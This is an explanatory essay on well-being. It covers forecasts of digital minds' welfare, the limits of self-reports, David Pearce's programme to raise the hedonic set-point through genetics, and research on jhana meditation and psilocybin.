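The forecasters disagreed about whether these minds would have good lives. On a scale from 1 (strongly negative) to 7 (strongly positive), their average forecast for the minds' total welfare ten years after the first such mind appears was 4.4, slightly above neutral. About a fifth of those who answered expected more bad than good. The optimists thought developers would design systems to be contented, partly because contented systems might work better, and that the systems could alter themselves to avoid distress. The pessimists worried about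 painful training, dull tasks and users who refuse to believe a machine can suffer.

Most respondents doubted that digital minds with more than a thousand times a human's capacity for welfare would matter much in the first decade. The median forecast was that these minds would account for 7.5% of all digital welfare, and the most common answer was zero. Some respondents questioned whether the comparison is meaningful, because nobody knows the limits of human happiness and suffering, and there may be no common scale for such different minds.

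Caviola and Saad warn that they probably recruited too many people who already consider digital minds likely or important. The forecasts are best read as a record of what these people believed in early 2025. Nobody can yet check them against a digital mind known to have experiences.

### When reports improve and behaviour does not

Suppose a clinic's average pain score falls from 7 to 4 over a year, but its patients sleep as badly as before, take as many painkillers and still avoid the stairs. The most likely explanation is that the scores are wrong. The patients may want to please their doctors, or they may have learned that high scores lead to more appointments.

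Behaviour is a reasonable check on self-reports because it normally follows them. Kaiser and Lepinteur cite research finding that people's satisfaction with their jobs, housing and health predicted whether they would later quit or make a change, and that the relationship was nearly linear. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy doubt that the same holds for intense pleasure and pain, since someone in extreme distress may wait to act until she can think clearly.

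Scores can also rise because people start using the scale differently. Plant imagines a man who rates his happiness at 8, has a serious accident and rates it at 8 again two years later. He may have recovered his old happiness, or he may have lowered his standard for a 10. Plant thinks recovery is usually the better explanation. People's scores return to normal after they marry or lose a partner, but only partly after they become disabled or unemployed. If people reset their scales after any major event, we would expect scores to return fully to normal in every case.

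Asking people directly whether their lives have changed helps check whether they use the rating scale the same way over time. In one dataset Plant describes, about 6,000 of 75,000 people said their lives had become better or worse than the year before, while their scores moved in the opposite direction. This could be due to poor memory or to a change in how they used the scale. Even when the researcher assumed that changes in scale use explained every case, the main findings about income and unemployment stayed in the same direction.

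Behaviour can mislead too. In Shriver's examples, people worked for small doses of drugs while reporting no pleasure. An observer who measured only how hard they worked would conclude that they enjoyed the drugs. When reports and behaviour conflict, researchers have to find out why before trusting either one.

This will be harder with digital minds, because developers can train a system's reports directly. A company could, for example, train its chatbot to describe itself as content. McClelland notes that some models leave certain kinds of chat when given the option, so researchers could check whether the chatbot still tried to end the conversations it used to avoid. But the company could train that behaviour away as well, and then neither the chatbot's words nor its choices would be good evidence of how it felt, if it felt anything.

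## Raising the everyday level of experience

Rating scales can usually show whether a change made people feel better, even if they can't show by how much. That is enough to start comparing ways of improving an ordinary day. Governments and charities mostly try to change people's circumstances, with better housing, steadier work or shorter hospital queues. Pearce thinks this will never be enough, and wants to change the hedonic set-point, the default level to which mood keeps returning. In Philosophy Now, he argues that because of this set-point, people with their present genes would suffer even in a Garden of Eden.

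### Pearce's programme

Pearce restated his aims in a 2025 interview, thirty years after *The Hedonistic Imperative*. He wants to abolish involuntary experience below "hedonic zero", the point where an experience feels neither good nor bad, and then to keep raising well-being above it.

Pearce is a negative utilitarian, which for him means that only suffering matters morally and happiness breaks ties between outcomes with equal suffering. He reconciles this with his goal of superhuman bliss by arguing that boredom, disappointment and the faintest regret are suffering too, and that a future without them would have to be wonderful. This doesn't quite follow, because the calm woman who craves nothing has no regrets either. His ethics therefore allows bliss but doesn't require it. He adds that people with very different moral and religious views could support the programme, just as they support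 painless surgery.

Pearce expects several methods to work together. Doctors could choose drugs to suit a patient's genome. Gene therapy could raise adults' set-point, though he thinks routine use is decades away. The largest change would come from parents choosing their children's genes. Qualia Computing's *Information-Sensitive Gradients of Bliss*, an extract from one of his essays, predicts that parents with this choice will rarely pick a gloomy temperament, partly because cheerful children are more enjoyable to bring up.

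In his manifesto, Pearce expected people to end suffering first in themselves, then in large land animals, then in small ones such as rodents, and last in sea animals. He still thinks this order is the most likely, but says gene drives could reverse it. An ordinary gene passes to about half of an animal's offspring, but a gene drive copies itself so that nearly all of them inherit it. It can therefore spread through a wild population even if it makes the animals slightly worse at surviving. Because it spreads from one generation to the next, it would change small sea creatures that breed quickly long before elephants.

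For farm animals, Pearce relies on cultured meat, grown from cells, which he expects to replace most animal farming later this century, with governments banning the rest. For wild animals, Pearce (2026), in an updated edition of *The Abolitionist Project*, proposes research on contraceptive vaccines to keep herds of large mammals from outgrowing their food. He also proposes gene drives to lower the fertility of species that produce huge numbers of short-lived young. Changing how wild animals feel would come later. Foxes would soon eat a rabbit that no longer feared them, which is one reason the programme also includes ending predation.

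Pearce fears that all this will take at least several centuries. Suffering will continue as long as some parents have children without editing their genes, and he thinks the scandal over He Jiankui, who created gene-edited babies in China, has stalled progress. Nobody has yet built even a small enclosed ecosystem without predators to show that one could work.

### Why he doesn't want constant bliss

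A woman who felt the same bliss at every moment would feel no better after taking her hand off a hot stove. Pearce wants gradients of bliss so that her feelings can still guide her. Touching the stove would feel worse than sitting in a chair, and sitting in a chair would feel worse than dinner with friends, but all three would feel wonderful. On this view, feelings can guide people as long as some feel better than others, even if none of them are bad. The extract on Qualia Computing suggests that our descendants' worst moments might be richer than today's peak experiences.

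Bostrom suggests in Philosophy Now that a system other than pain could make us pull a hand off a stove. With a good enough reflex or alarm, someone could in principle be constantly blissful and still be safe. But Paul Brand's leprosy patients ignored sensors that warned them of danger without hurting them, which is a reason not to rely on alarms. Pearce's signal, a drop from superb to merely excellent wellbeing, would be felt, but it wouldn't hurt. Nobody knows whether people would respond to it as reliably as to a burn.

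### Moving the scale up

Suppose a burn scores −8 for a woman, resting 0 and a good meal +5, on a cardinal scale with a true zero. Someone then alters her brain so that any experience that used to score x now scores 80 + 2x.

| | Burn | Rest | Meal | Burn to rest | Rest to meal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | −8 | 0 | +5 | 8 | 5 |
| After | 64 | 80 | 90 | 16 | 10 |

Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit gives new numbers to the same warmth. Here the scale stays fixed and her feelings change.

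She still ranks the three experiences in the same order. The step from burn to rest is still 1.6 times as large as the step from rest to meal, so she should take the same gambles. Suppose she can stay at rest or try a dish that will either please her as much as the meal or burn her mouth. Before the change, the dish was worth trying if the chance of a burn was below 5 in 13, or about 38%. Afterwards the limit is 10 in 26, which is the same. This supports Pearce's claim that a higher set-point needn't change anyone's preferences or relationships. But he admits that this is the "homely story" he tells conservative audiences, and that he expects life to change beyond recognition.

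The change may stop her from reacting to injury. If her brain starts an escape only when a feeling falls below zero, she will leave her hand on the stove, because the burn still scores 64. The designers would have to make her react to any sharp drop below 80 instead. They would also need enough room at the top of the scale. If no brain could feel better than 90 and they wanted even a burn to score 88, the gap between rest and a meal would shrink from 5 points to less than 1, a difference that ordinary mood swings could easily hide.

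Decisions about how long to live depend on where zero lies. Suppose she will die painlessly today unless she has an operation, which would give her ten hours of pain as bad as the burn and then ten hours at rest. Those twenty hours add up to −80 before the change, so she should refuse the operation, but they add up to 1,440 after it, so she should accept.

She should also take fewer risks with her life. Suppose she has 100,000 waking hours left, about 17 years, with an average score of +1, so dying would lose her 100,000 points. If an hour-long restaurant meal is 5 points better than staying at home, it is worth up to a 1 in 20,000 risk of dying on the way. After the change, the meal is 10 points better than staying at home, but her remaining hours average 82, so dying would lose her 8.2 million points. The meal is then worth a risk of at most 1 in 820,000, so she should be 41 times as careful.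 Someone who always feels wonderful may or may not actually be more careful.

How many beings to create also depends on where zero lies. On the total view, which adds up the well-being of everyone in a population, a being whose whole life feels like the burn subtracts 8 points an hour from the total before the change and adds 64 afterwards. This puts two of Pearce's proposals for wild animals, gene editing and lowering fertility, in conflict. If a fish that starves soon after hatching has a life below zero, that is a reason to want fewer such fish. But if gene editing had raised even its worst moments to 64, lowering the fertility of its species would reduce the total. Pearce avoids the conflict because he gives priority to what lies below zero.

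### Genes and circumstances

The heritability of well-being is the share of the differences in people's well-being that is associated with differences in their genes. Researchers estimate it by comparing identical twins, who share all their genes, with fraternal twins, who share about half. *Genetics of Wellbeing and Its Components* (Bartels, 2015) reviewed 30 studies of twins and their families and found heritability estimates from 0 to 64%. *Worldwide Well-Being* (Røysamb, Moffitt and colleagues, 2023) reports pooled estimates between 32% and 40%. Heritability doesn't show how much any one person's mood could change.

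Most twin studies also compare people within one country, so they can't measure the effect of anything that everyone in that country shares. Røysamb and colleagues had no worldwide twin data, so they simulated 1,000 identical and 1,000 fraternal pairs in each of 157 countries, using each country's real average and spread of scores. They set the correlation between twins within a country at 0.38 for identical pairs and 0.19 for fraternal pairs. When they pooled the countries, the correlations rose to 0.50 and 0.34. Heritability, calculated as twice the difference between the two correlations, was therefore 32%. The environment that twins share accounted for about 18% of the variation, compared with none within countries.

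The reason is that national averages differ so much, from about 2.4 out of 10 in Afghanistan to 7.8 in Finland. This counts against Pearce's remark about Eden, since living in a peaceful, rich country seems to keep people's scores permanently high. But the simulation treats anything a country's people have in common as environment, and people in the survey evaluated their lives rather than reporting how they felt. The evidence also can't show that better circumstances would lift anyone far above the happiest people alive today, which is what Pearce wants.

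Finding the genes involved has been much harder. Researchers have linked more than 300 places in the genome to well-being, but according to *Epigenome-wide association study meta-analysis of wellbeing* (Bartels, van de Weijer and colleagues, 2026), together these explain only about 1% of the differences between people. A genetic score explained 0.43% of the differences among 2,078 Dutch participants. Even identical twins can differ widely. In 16 of 624 pairs, the happier twins averaged 31 points on a life-satisfaction questionnaire and their co-twins averaged 11, compared with 27 for the whole sample.

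A rough calculation shows that screening embryos for high well-being scores could do little at present, although Pearce (2026) calls the case for it "already overwhelming". The best of five embryos would typically score 1.16 standard deviations above their average. Siblings' scores vary about 0.7 times as much as strangers' scores, and a score that explains 0.43% of the differences in well-being has a correlation of about 0.066 with it. Multiplying these three numbers gives a gain of about 0.05 standard deviations, or 0.3 points on the questionnaire. The gain would be smaller if the score predicts differences between siblings less well than differences between strangers.

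*Genome-wide association study of positive and negative affect reveals shared genetic architecture* (Slaney, Mac Giollabhui and colleagues, 2026) looked at feelings instead of life satisfaction. About 58,000 people in the northern Netherlands rated how strongly they had felt emotions such as excitement and nervousness over four weeks. No single genetic variant was reliably linked to positive or negative feeling.

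### A woman who feels almost no pain

Pearce's main example of what genes can do is Jo Cameron, a Scottish woman who needed almost no pain relief after a normally painful hand operation at 66. *Microdeletion in a FAAH pseudogene identified in a patient* (Habib, Okorokov and colleagues, 2019) reports that she had also had a hip replaced without having felt how badly it had worn. Scotch bonnet chillies gave her only a "pleasant glow" in the mouth. She scored zero on questionnaires for anxiety and depression and said she never panicked, even in a recent car accident.

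The gene *FAAH* makes an enzyme that breaks down anandamide, which acts on the same receptors as cannabis. Cameron has a common variant of the gene that weakens the enzyme. She is also missing about 8,000 letters of DNA from one copy of a neighbouring gene, *FAAH-OUT*. Her blood contained about 70% more anandamide than the average of four other people. Her son has the deletion but not the variant, and reports feeling less pain than most people. Her mother and daughter don't have the deletion and seem to feel pain normally.

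To see what the deletion does, Mikaeili, Habib and colleagues cut the same stretch of DNA out of one copy of the chromosome in human kidney cells (*Molecular basis of FAAH-OUT-associated human pain insensitivity*, 2023). The activity of *FAAH* fell by about half. This explains how the deletion could weaken the enzyme, but an experiment on cells can't show whether the deletion makes people cheerful.

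A single family is also weak evidence for that claim, because relatives share much more than one deletion. In 2024 the blogger Scott Alexander reported that someone had searched UK Biobank, a large British health database, and found several people with both mutations but no unusual resistance to pain. There are similar doubts about other pain genes. *NaV1.7, 1.8 and 1.9 mutations linked to painful channelopathies* examined mutations that earlier researchers had blamed for painful nerve disorders. For 17 groups of mutations, each with more than 50 carriers in UK Biobank, it found no link with chronic pain or the use of painkillers. Doctors find rare mutations by testing patients with striking symptoms, so they seldom see carriers without symptoms.

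Drugs that block the enzyme haven't reproduced Cameron's condition. A Pfizer drug raised anandamide about tenfold but didn't give useful pain relief to people with osteoarthritis. Cameron's level was less than twice normal, so extra anandamide in an adult's blood is unlikely to fully explain her condition. Another such drug caused a fatal brain reaction in a trial, which researchers later traced to the drug's effects on targets other than the enzyme. By 2023, none of these drugs had reached clinical use.

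Cameron's case report doesn't support Pearce's (2026) description of her as unimpaired by any functional or behavioural measure. She had long-standing memory lapses and many scars on her arms and hands, had broken a wrist without pain, and often smelled her own flesh burning before she noticed an injury. People who can't feel pain at all are in even more danger, since they can go on using a broken or burned limb. *Optical genome mapping identifies a homozygous deletion in the non-coding region* describes a family in which a deletion affecting another pain gene, *SCN9A*, had left several members unable to feel pain. These members also had no sense of smell, so the smell of burning couldn't have warned them of an injury.

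On the scale above, a burn seems to rate about 0 for Cameron, the same as rest, instead of −8. Pearce wants burns to feel good but still worse than rest. Cameron's case is good evidence that a person can live cheerfully with little pain or anxiety, but not that small differences in well-being can replace pain as a warning.

### Getting used to good and bad

People may adapt to whatever raises their mood. *Letting Go of the Negative, Holding on to the Positive?* (Yartsev, John and Ayduk, 2025) reports two experiments in which people viewed emotional pictures ten times each and rated how the picture made them feel after every viewing. On a scale from 0 to 30, reactions to pleasant pictures faded by 0.63 points per viewing in the first experiment (104 people, mostly students) and by 0.37 in the second (more than 200 people). Reactions to unpleasant pictures faded by 0.45 and 0.25 points.

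These differences were small and appeared mainly in people with high anxiety. Less anxious people got used to both kinds of picture at similar rates. The experiments also lasted only minutes, so we can learn little from them about how people adapt to a marriage or an illness. Studies of major events follow people for years, but researchers can't randomly assign anyone to win a lottery or lose the use of their legs.

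Pearce (2026) says that lottery winners and paraplegics both return to their old level of happiness, but Plant describes evidence that people recover only partly from disability or unemployment. If lasting hardship can hold mood down, removing it can raise mood permanently. A drug or implant might work for a month and then lose its effect as the brain adjusts. To detect this, researchers would need to keep sampling people's moods for years and compare the results with those of similar people who had a sham treatment.

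### Wanting without enjoying

Brain stimulation seems to avoid adaptation. Rats with electrodes in their so-called pleasure centres press a lever to stimulate them until they collapse, without stopping to eat, drink or sleep. Pearce adds that starving rats won't cross an electrified grid to reach food but will cross it to stimulate their brain's dopamine system.

These experiments measure only how much the rats want the stimulation, so they don't show that the rats are in bliss. Wanting and liking don't always go together, as in Shriver's examples of drugs and sugar. An electrode could create an overwhelming urge to press a lever but very little enjoyment. Pearce calls the image of the frenzied rats deceptive because dopamine-driven euphoria can make animals explore more and find more activities rewarding, but this too is mainly evidence about motivation.

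Researchers could ask human patients to rate their experience during stimulation, count how often the patients choose it, and sample their moods for the rest of the day. If a patient used the device constantly while her ratings stayed flat, the device would be producing craving instead of pleasure. If she enjoyed each session but felt duller the rest of the time, it might not be raising her everyday level of experience.

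### How far anyone has got

The Far Out Initiative, which Joshua Michael Sparks founded in 2023 in conversation with Pearce, set out to reproduce Cameron's condition in adults and farm animals. It has since abandoned that plan. The initiative's *An Update* (2026) cites the failed Pfizer trial, the UK Biobank carriers and problems with delivering the genes. It also argues that Cameron's mutations shaped her brain from before birth, and that no treatment in adulthood could reproduce that development.

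The group now wants to use focused ultrasound to calm brain circuits involved in defeat, lasting anxiety and the unpleasantness of pain. The ultrasound would pass through a window in the skull, and the treatment would leave normal reactions to real threats intact. The first candidates would be people with severe depression, pain or anxiety that other treatments haven't helped. In May 2026 the group was trying to raise $100,000 to cover about a year of its founder's work, publications, legal costs and the search for partners. The plan is at an early stage, and the need for a skull window makes it an unlikely way to raise the mood of healthy people.

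Psychiatric researchers are still studying drugs that block the FAAH enzyme. *New psychiatric treatments to boost brain bliss molecule not yet delivering* (2026), a release from the Australian research institute NeuRA about a review of these drugs, says they are unlikely to be a universal solution, though some patients may benefit more than others. Treatments for illness have progressed more than ways to improve ordinary mood. For example, American regulators approved esketamine for treatment-resistant depression in 2019.

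Pearce (2026) also reports that by 2025 researchers were keeping gene-edited animals with raised set-points and had seen no significant harm to their behaviour. This would be the most direct test of his programme so far. However, he names no laboratory or species, so the report deserves little weight until someone can trace it to a study.

### Motivation, sympathy and injustice

The psychiatrist Bruce Charlton told Philosophy Now that a perfectly happy society would probably lose out to one whose members sacrificed happiness for wealth or status. Pearce replied that elation goes with energy and assertiveness, and that low-ranking rats given Prozac stop letting others dominate them. Charlton accepted that happy people are often driven, but still thought a society could win by making its citizens a little less happy and a little more driven.

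Charlton is right only if drive and happiness conflict. If the gaps between feelings motivate people, designers could keep those gaps wide but place them high on the scale, making people both happy and ambitious. If people need to feel bad to make a great effort, Charlton's driven society has the advantage. Researchers could check anyone with a raised set-point for early signs of lost motivation, such as pulling away from heat more slowly, putting off medical appointments or abandoning difficult projects.

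People who never feel bad might also fail to notice when others do. In the comments under the Qualia Computing extract, a defender of the programme concedes that bliss doesn't make people kind. Bostrom warns that even sadness and jealousy have natural functions, and that we could lose something by trimming them. Pearce (2026) answers that people who have suffered greatly are not, on average, more empathetic than those who have been spared. Even if that is true, nearly everyone in both groups has felt some pain and knows roughly what it is like. A better test would be to show people videos of patients before and after raising the viewers' set-points, and compare the viewers' guesses about the patients' pain with the patients' own ratings. If the guesses fell further below the ratings after the change, the viewers would be losing the ability to recognise pain.

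Another worry is that contented people will put up with injustice. Pearce argues that his programme would preserve the autonomy and depth of feeling that the citizens of *Brave New World* lost along with their suffering. He also thinks very happy people are harder to dominate. But the woman on the shifted scale had reason to become 41 times as careful with her life. She might still strike for better pay, but refuse to protest against a dictator when doing so was dangerous, even if she would have taken that risk before. Her reason would be that she had more to lose, not that she was complacent.

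A government might also find it cheaper to raise people's moods than to repair their homes. The Far Out Initiative concluded that its original plan would have sedated the population instead of liberating it. The warning sign would be a fall in complaints, strikes and resignations while wages and safety stayed as bad as before. People may be wary of such schemes. In a British poll that Philosophy Now reported in 2006, 81% wanted the government to aim for the greatest happiness instead of the greatest wealth, but 72% would refuse a legal drug that made them happy without side effects.

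### Consent of people not yet born

Unlike adults offered a drug, children can't consent to the genes their parents choose. Pearce (2026) replies that parents already impose a language, an economic system, and often a religion on their children, and that a strict requirement for consent would also forbid correcting inherited diseases.

The comparison with disease is strongest for children who would otherwise face severe pain or depression, since almost anyone would want to avoid those. It is weaker when the aim is to raise a healthy child's mood far above the usual range, especially if most adults would refuse to take a happiness drug. A grown child can also learn another language or leave a religion, but she may be unable to undo a genetic change and could pass it to her own children.

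Pearce could answer that children with high set-points would be glad to have them. They probably would, but a very cheerful person might be glad of almost anything, so their approval is weak evidence that the choice was right. Researchers could get better evidence by first developing a temporary or reversible treatment with the same effect and offering it to adults. If many adults stopped taking it once they knew what it was like, parents would have a strong reason not to make the change permanent for their children.

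## Reaching kinds of experience no one has had

Raising a person's set-point makes familiar experiences such as rest, dinner and the company of friends feel better, but it doesn't add new kinds of experience. The goal of better experience also includes kinds no human has ever had. These are much harder to choose between. A woman can roughly imagine a more cheerful version of her week, but not what it would be like to sense the Earth's magnetic field, as some animals do.

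### What "higher" could mean

People who hope for higher forms of experience may have very different things in mind:

| Meaning | Example | What could rank it | Why more isn't always better |
|---|---|---|---|
| More intense | A joy stronger than any that people now feel | Valence | Pain can become more intense too |
| More unified | Hearing an orchestra as a single thing | People's reports, perhaps with a measure of how integrated their brain activity is | A severe pain can also fill the whole mind |
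| Richer in content | Noticing layers of structure in a familiar song | How many things a person can tell apart | The extra detail may be clutter |
| A new sense or emotion | Feeling which way is north | Nothing, since newness alone gives no order | A new emotion could be a new kind of dread |
| A different sense of self | No longer feeling separate from one's surroundings | Questionnaires, which show only how large the change is | The same change can terrify people |

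Judged by valence alone, a stronger pleasure is better than a weaker one, and other kinds of change are better only if they feel better. Someone can judge one experience more unified or richer than another without judging it better. Anyone who calls such an experience "higher" regardless of how it feels is relying on a further standard and should say what it is.

### A large space of possible minds

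In *Transhumanist Values*, Bostrom (2003) argues that human minds reach only a tiny part of the space of possible modes of being. Chimpanzees lack the brains to understand philosophy or the subtleties of human relationships, and humans may likewise lack the brains to understand things that minds with much greater capacities could. Some animals have sonar or can sense electricity, and Bostrom sees no fundamental obstacle to giving people a sense for infrared light or radio signals. Humour and the appreciation of music are special faculties that humans happen to have, and there may be others that they lack.

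In his 2008 essay on becoming posthuman, Bostrom compares the modes of being open to someone with present human capacities with those open to someone with a far longer healthy life, greater intelligence and a wider range of emotions. The second set is enormously larger, so he asks why anyone should suppose that the first already contains all the best ways to live. He compares humanity to a tribe that has always lived in a deep, narrow valley. A sage climbs the ridge and sees plains, lakes and forests stretching to the horizon. Even before exploring this land, the tribe could reasonably expect it to hold something of great value because it is so large.

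Bostrom concludes that a serious possibility of something precious outside the human range is enough to give people a reason to develop the means to "go there and find out". He accepts that some posthuman lives would be wretched.

The argument does make it likely that some very good modes of being exist, since a larger and more varied space offers more chances for one. But it also makes it likely that some are worse than anything humans have suffered. The size of the space doesn't show how many bad states there are for each good one, which an explorer would want to know. The tribe is also better placed, because its sage has seen the lakes and its members already know what water and timber are good for.

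### Valuing what no one can imagine

Bostrom argues that people can have a reason to want a state that nobody can imagine. He draws on the philosopher David Lewis's theory of value, on which the things that are valuable for you are exactly those you would wish to desire if you knew them perfectly and thought about them as clearly as you could. What is valuable for people then depends on their present dispositions, but they may not know what those dispositions are.

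An eight-year-old boy may find kissing disgusting and still be disposed to value romantic love once he knows what it is. Bostrom thinks adults may likewise be disposed to value emotions that only posthumans could feel, once they know what those emotions are. Exploring such emotions wouldn't require people to give up their present values, and might show them what some of those values are.

This explains how an unimaginable state could matter to people now, but it doesn't show that any particular state does. Bostrom concedes that even if everyone thought becoming posthuman was desirable, they could be wrong, because no one today is perfectly rational, informed or acquainted with what it would involve.

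The requirement of perfect acquaintance also causes trouble because becoming acquainted with an experience can change what a person wants. To become acquainted with a new emotion, a woman would need a brain that can produce it. If the operation that gives her this brain also changes her desires, her approval afterwards may reflect the new brain rather than the dispositions she had before. If the only test were whether people want something after trying it, a drug that makes everyone who tries it crave more would pass. Lewis's condition is stricter because people must want to have the desire, and many addicts want to be rid of their craving. But a drug that changed more of their desires could remove that wish too. The theory gives the clearest answers when acquaintance only adds knowledge, as when someone who has never heard music hears it for the first time.

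### A letter from a possible future

In *Letter from Utopia*, Bostrom (2008) imagines a letter to people today from a being who has reached a kind of experience no one has had. The writer is one of the reader's possible future selves and asks the reader to help bring it into existence. It begins by recalling the reader's best moment, perhaps one of love or triumph, and how quickly that moment faded into ordinary life. The writer says that moment is no closer to the happiness it feels now than the word "sun" written in yellow ink is to the sun.

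The writer insists that its experience is "not more of what you have". It has lived through human life in many forms and places, and has ideas that can form only after so much experience. It urges humans to protect life against ageing and disease, expand the mind's abilities and raise well-being. These changes can be as gradual as growing up, and the writer tells people to go slowly until they have the wisdom to make them well.

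The writer also promises that anyone who visited for a day would call the place home. This is weaker support than it sounds, because a day on a strongly addictive drug might have the same effect. The letter is fiction, so it can't be evidence that such a life is possible. But it illustrates the position of someone who really had to choose. They would have an enthusiastic report from a writer who admits that words can't convey the life being described.

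### Absorbed states in meditation

Some people today report states that most others have never had. Among these are the jhanas, eight states of deep absorption that Buddhists have described for over two thousand years. *The neuroscience of highly stable, positive, and refined states of consciousness* (Yang, Potash and colleagues, 2025) associates the first two with joy and bliss, the third with contentment and the fourth with equanimity. In the last four, sensory experience and thoughts about oneself fade, and awareness seems boundless or empty.

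The bliss therefore comes early, and meditators regard the calmer, emptier states that follow as more advanced. Someone who cared only about valence might stop at the second state, while someone who valued richness would object that the states get worse as they become emptier. Bostrom's letter-writer has a mind filled with everything humans have lived through, but a meditator in the eighth state is aware of almost nothing. Both count as higher in some sense, so they don't belong on a single scale with ordinary life at the bottom.

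Much of the research on jhana consists of repeated measurements of one expert. Chowdhury, Bianciardi and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal neurophenomenology of advanced concentration absorption meditation*, combined brain scans with electrical recordings from a meditator who had practised for more than 23,000 hours. During jhana, activity across the brain became more closely connected, and separate brain networks became less distinct. Electrical rhythms weakened and signals became more irregular. These changes accompanied the meditator's reports of bliss.

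The irregularity is a problem for the symmetry theory of valence. Johnson predicted that more pleasant brain states would compress better, but Chowdhury and colleagues found an increase in a measure of how hard a signal is to compress. They studied one meditator and made the comparison with ordinary mental tasks, so the result doesn't refute the theory, but the theory's supporters should still have to explain it.

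*Integrated Phenomenology and Brain Connectivity Demonstrate Changes in Nonlinear Processing* (2025) reports electrical recordings from 29 sessions with a meditator who had over 20,000 hours of practice. Measures of irregular, non-rhythmic links between brain areas distinguished the jhanas better than a measure of synchronised rhythms did. Adding the meditator's own ratings of attention improved the results, which suggests that the ratings contain information the recordings lack.

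Some of these case studies may be of the same person. *Dynamic brain states underlying advanced concentrative absorption meditation* (Treves, Yang and colleagues, 2025) analysed 27 scanned runs of jhana from one person. *Machine Learning-Based Classification of Jhana Advanced Concentrative Absorption Meditation* (Kumar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested its method on a man who also had 27 runs. Both papers come from the same research programme at Massachusetts General Hospital, so they probably studied the same man.

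Yang and colleagues scanned a group of 20 experts who had practised for an average of about 20,500 hours, equivalent to ten years of full-time work. The experts moved through the eight jhana states, pressing a button at each change. For comparison, they also counted down from 10,000 in fives and recalled the past week. In jhana, activity fell in frontal areas of the brain and rose in areas towards the back. The overall strength of large-scale patterns of activity mostly fell too, whereas an earlier case study by the same programme had found that it rose, which is a good reason not to generalise from one expert.

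Kumar and colleagues trained a computer to recognise the states from scans of the same 20 people. Across 19 comparisons between two conditions, it was right about 66% of the time. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, its average score was 0.24. It did best at telling the first state from the sixth, with 74% accuracy. But it could barely distinguish the fourth state from counting (54%) and couldn't distinguish it from remembering the past week (49%). A scanner therefore can't yet confirm that someone has reached a particular jhana or that it feels wonderful.

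Different people may use the word "jhana" for different experiences. *The Human Default Consciousness and Its Disruption*, a 2019 study of experienced meditators, says that none of them would claim complete mastery. Its researchers had earlier failed to find a clear electrical signature for each state when they relied on meditators' own reports. *The Spiral of Attention, Arousal, and Release*, which compares jhana with speaking in tongues, starts from the idea that people's words and concepts help shape the experiences they report. A meditator who has read for years that bliss comes before equanimity may be more likely to find them in that order.

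Even so, the reports are good evidence that some people can produce strong pleasure without food, company or drugs, though we can't learn much from them about which state is best. Yang and colleagues asked for ratings of bliss in the first two states, contentment in the third and equanimity in the fourth, so their data can't show which of these felt better. Yang and colleagues expect jhana to improve well-being more than ordinary mindfulness does, but say that no trial has compared the two. *Mindfulness, cognition, and long-term meditators* (Ehmann, Sezer and colleagues, 2025) cites preliminary evidence that long-term meditators find pain less unpleasant. But most people who found meditation useless or distressing stopped long before they could join such a study.

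### Psychedelics and lasting well-being

Psilocybin, the active drug in magic mushrooms, takes hours instead of years to produce an unfamiliar state. Lyons, Spriggs and colleagues (2026), in *Human brain changes after first psilocybin use*, gave it to 28 healthy people who had never taken a psychedelic. Everyone received 1 mg, too little to have a noticeable effect, and 25 mg a month later. All but one said the larger dose produced the most unusual state of consciousness of their lives, and the other person ranked it in their top five.

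A month after the high dose, participants scored about 4.7 points higher on a well-being questionnaire than a month after the low dose, a moderate difference. The brain's electrical signals also became harder to compress during the experience, and people whose signals changed more tended to gain more well-being. But everyone took the doses in the same order, and the high dose was impossible to mistake for the low one. Participants may also have expected such a strange experience to benefit them, which could have raised their scores.

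*Effects of psilocybin on personality, psychiatric symptoms, and values* (Kerr-Gaffney, Myrtle and colleagues, 2026) has a better comparison, from a trial that randomly assigned 89 healthy people to 10 mg of psilocybin, 25 mg or a placebo. After 85 days, the groups didn't differ in personality or psychiatric symptoms, but the people who had taken psilocybin reported larger changes in their values. For example, their self-acceptance had risen by about half a point more than the placebo group's, on a scale from −2 to +2.

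That questionnaire asked people how much they thought they had changed. When the researchers instead compared empathy and social responsibility scores from before and after the drug, they found no difference between the groups. Most participants could probably tell whether they had taken psilocybin, so some of the reported change may reflect what they believed the drug does. The two doses also had similar effects on values, which doesn't support the idea that a stronger dose leads to a larger lasting change.

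The lack of change in symptoms doesn't contradict Lyons and colleagues, because healthy people have few symptoms to lose and may still feel better. *Well-being as a primary endpoint in clinical trials* discusses a similar result in depressed patients. In a 2021 trial, psilocybin didn't significantly outperform the antidepressant escitalopram on the main measure of depression, but it did on a measure of well-being.

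Longer studies have weaker controls. *Psychedelic-Assisted Therapies for Psychosocial Symptoms in Cancer* describes patients whose average score for anxiety and depression fell from 16.5 to 4.4 within about eight months of a trial of psilocybin. After four and a half years it was 7.3, so most of the improvement had lasted. But patients had switched treatments partway through the trial, so by then there was no untreated group to compare them with. *Connectedness as a candidate pathway linking psilocybin retreat experiences to sustained wellbeing* followed people for a year after a retreat, but they all had group sessions with a psychologist as well as the drug, so their well-being could have improved because of the company.

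The benefits may also depend on who takes the drug. *Naturally Derived Psilocybin for Therapeutic Use* reports on a survey of 2,833 users in which gains in spiritual well-being lasted for white participants but faded among participants of colour. Together, these studies make it plausible that one strange experience can improve ordinary life for months. They don't show that the strange experience was itself better than ordinary ones, since even a frightening experience could have good effects.

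### When it goes badly

Both routes can do harm. *Survey Study of Challenging Experiences after Ingesting Psilocybin Mushrooms* (Carbonaro et al., 2016) asked 1,993 people about their worst bad trip. About 39% ranked it among the five most challenging experiences of their lives, and 11% said they had put themselves or someone else at risk of physical harm. Yet 84% said they had benefited from it. The survey included only people who had had a bad trip, so it doesn't show how common bad trips are.

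Trials are safer partly because they exclude people at higher risk. Kerr-Gaffney and colleagues excluded from their psilocybin trial anyone with a history of psychiatric disorder, or with a parent, sibling or child who had one. Their results therefore can't show how safe the drug would be for everyone who might want to use it to explore new kinds of experience.

For *The Varieties of Contemplative Experience* (2017), Lindahl and colleagues interviewed Western Buddhists who had experienced difficulties with meditation. Many described fear, panic or a disturbing loss of their sense of self, and some had trouble for years. The 2019 study of jhana recorded seizure-like bursts of electrical activity. Its meditators had not come to the researchers as patients, so this activity may be harmless in them, but it is a reason for caution with beginners or people with epilepsy.

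### Choosing what one can't judge beforehand

In *Transformative Experience*, L. A. Paul (2014) imagines that you have one chance to become a vampire. Your friends have all done it and say they love it, but they also say no human can understand what it is like. You would normally choose by imagining each life and deciding which you preferred, but you can't imagine life as a vampire. Becoming one may also change what you want, so it is unclear whether to choose by your present preferences or your later ones.

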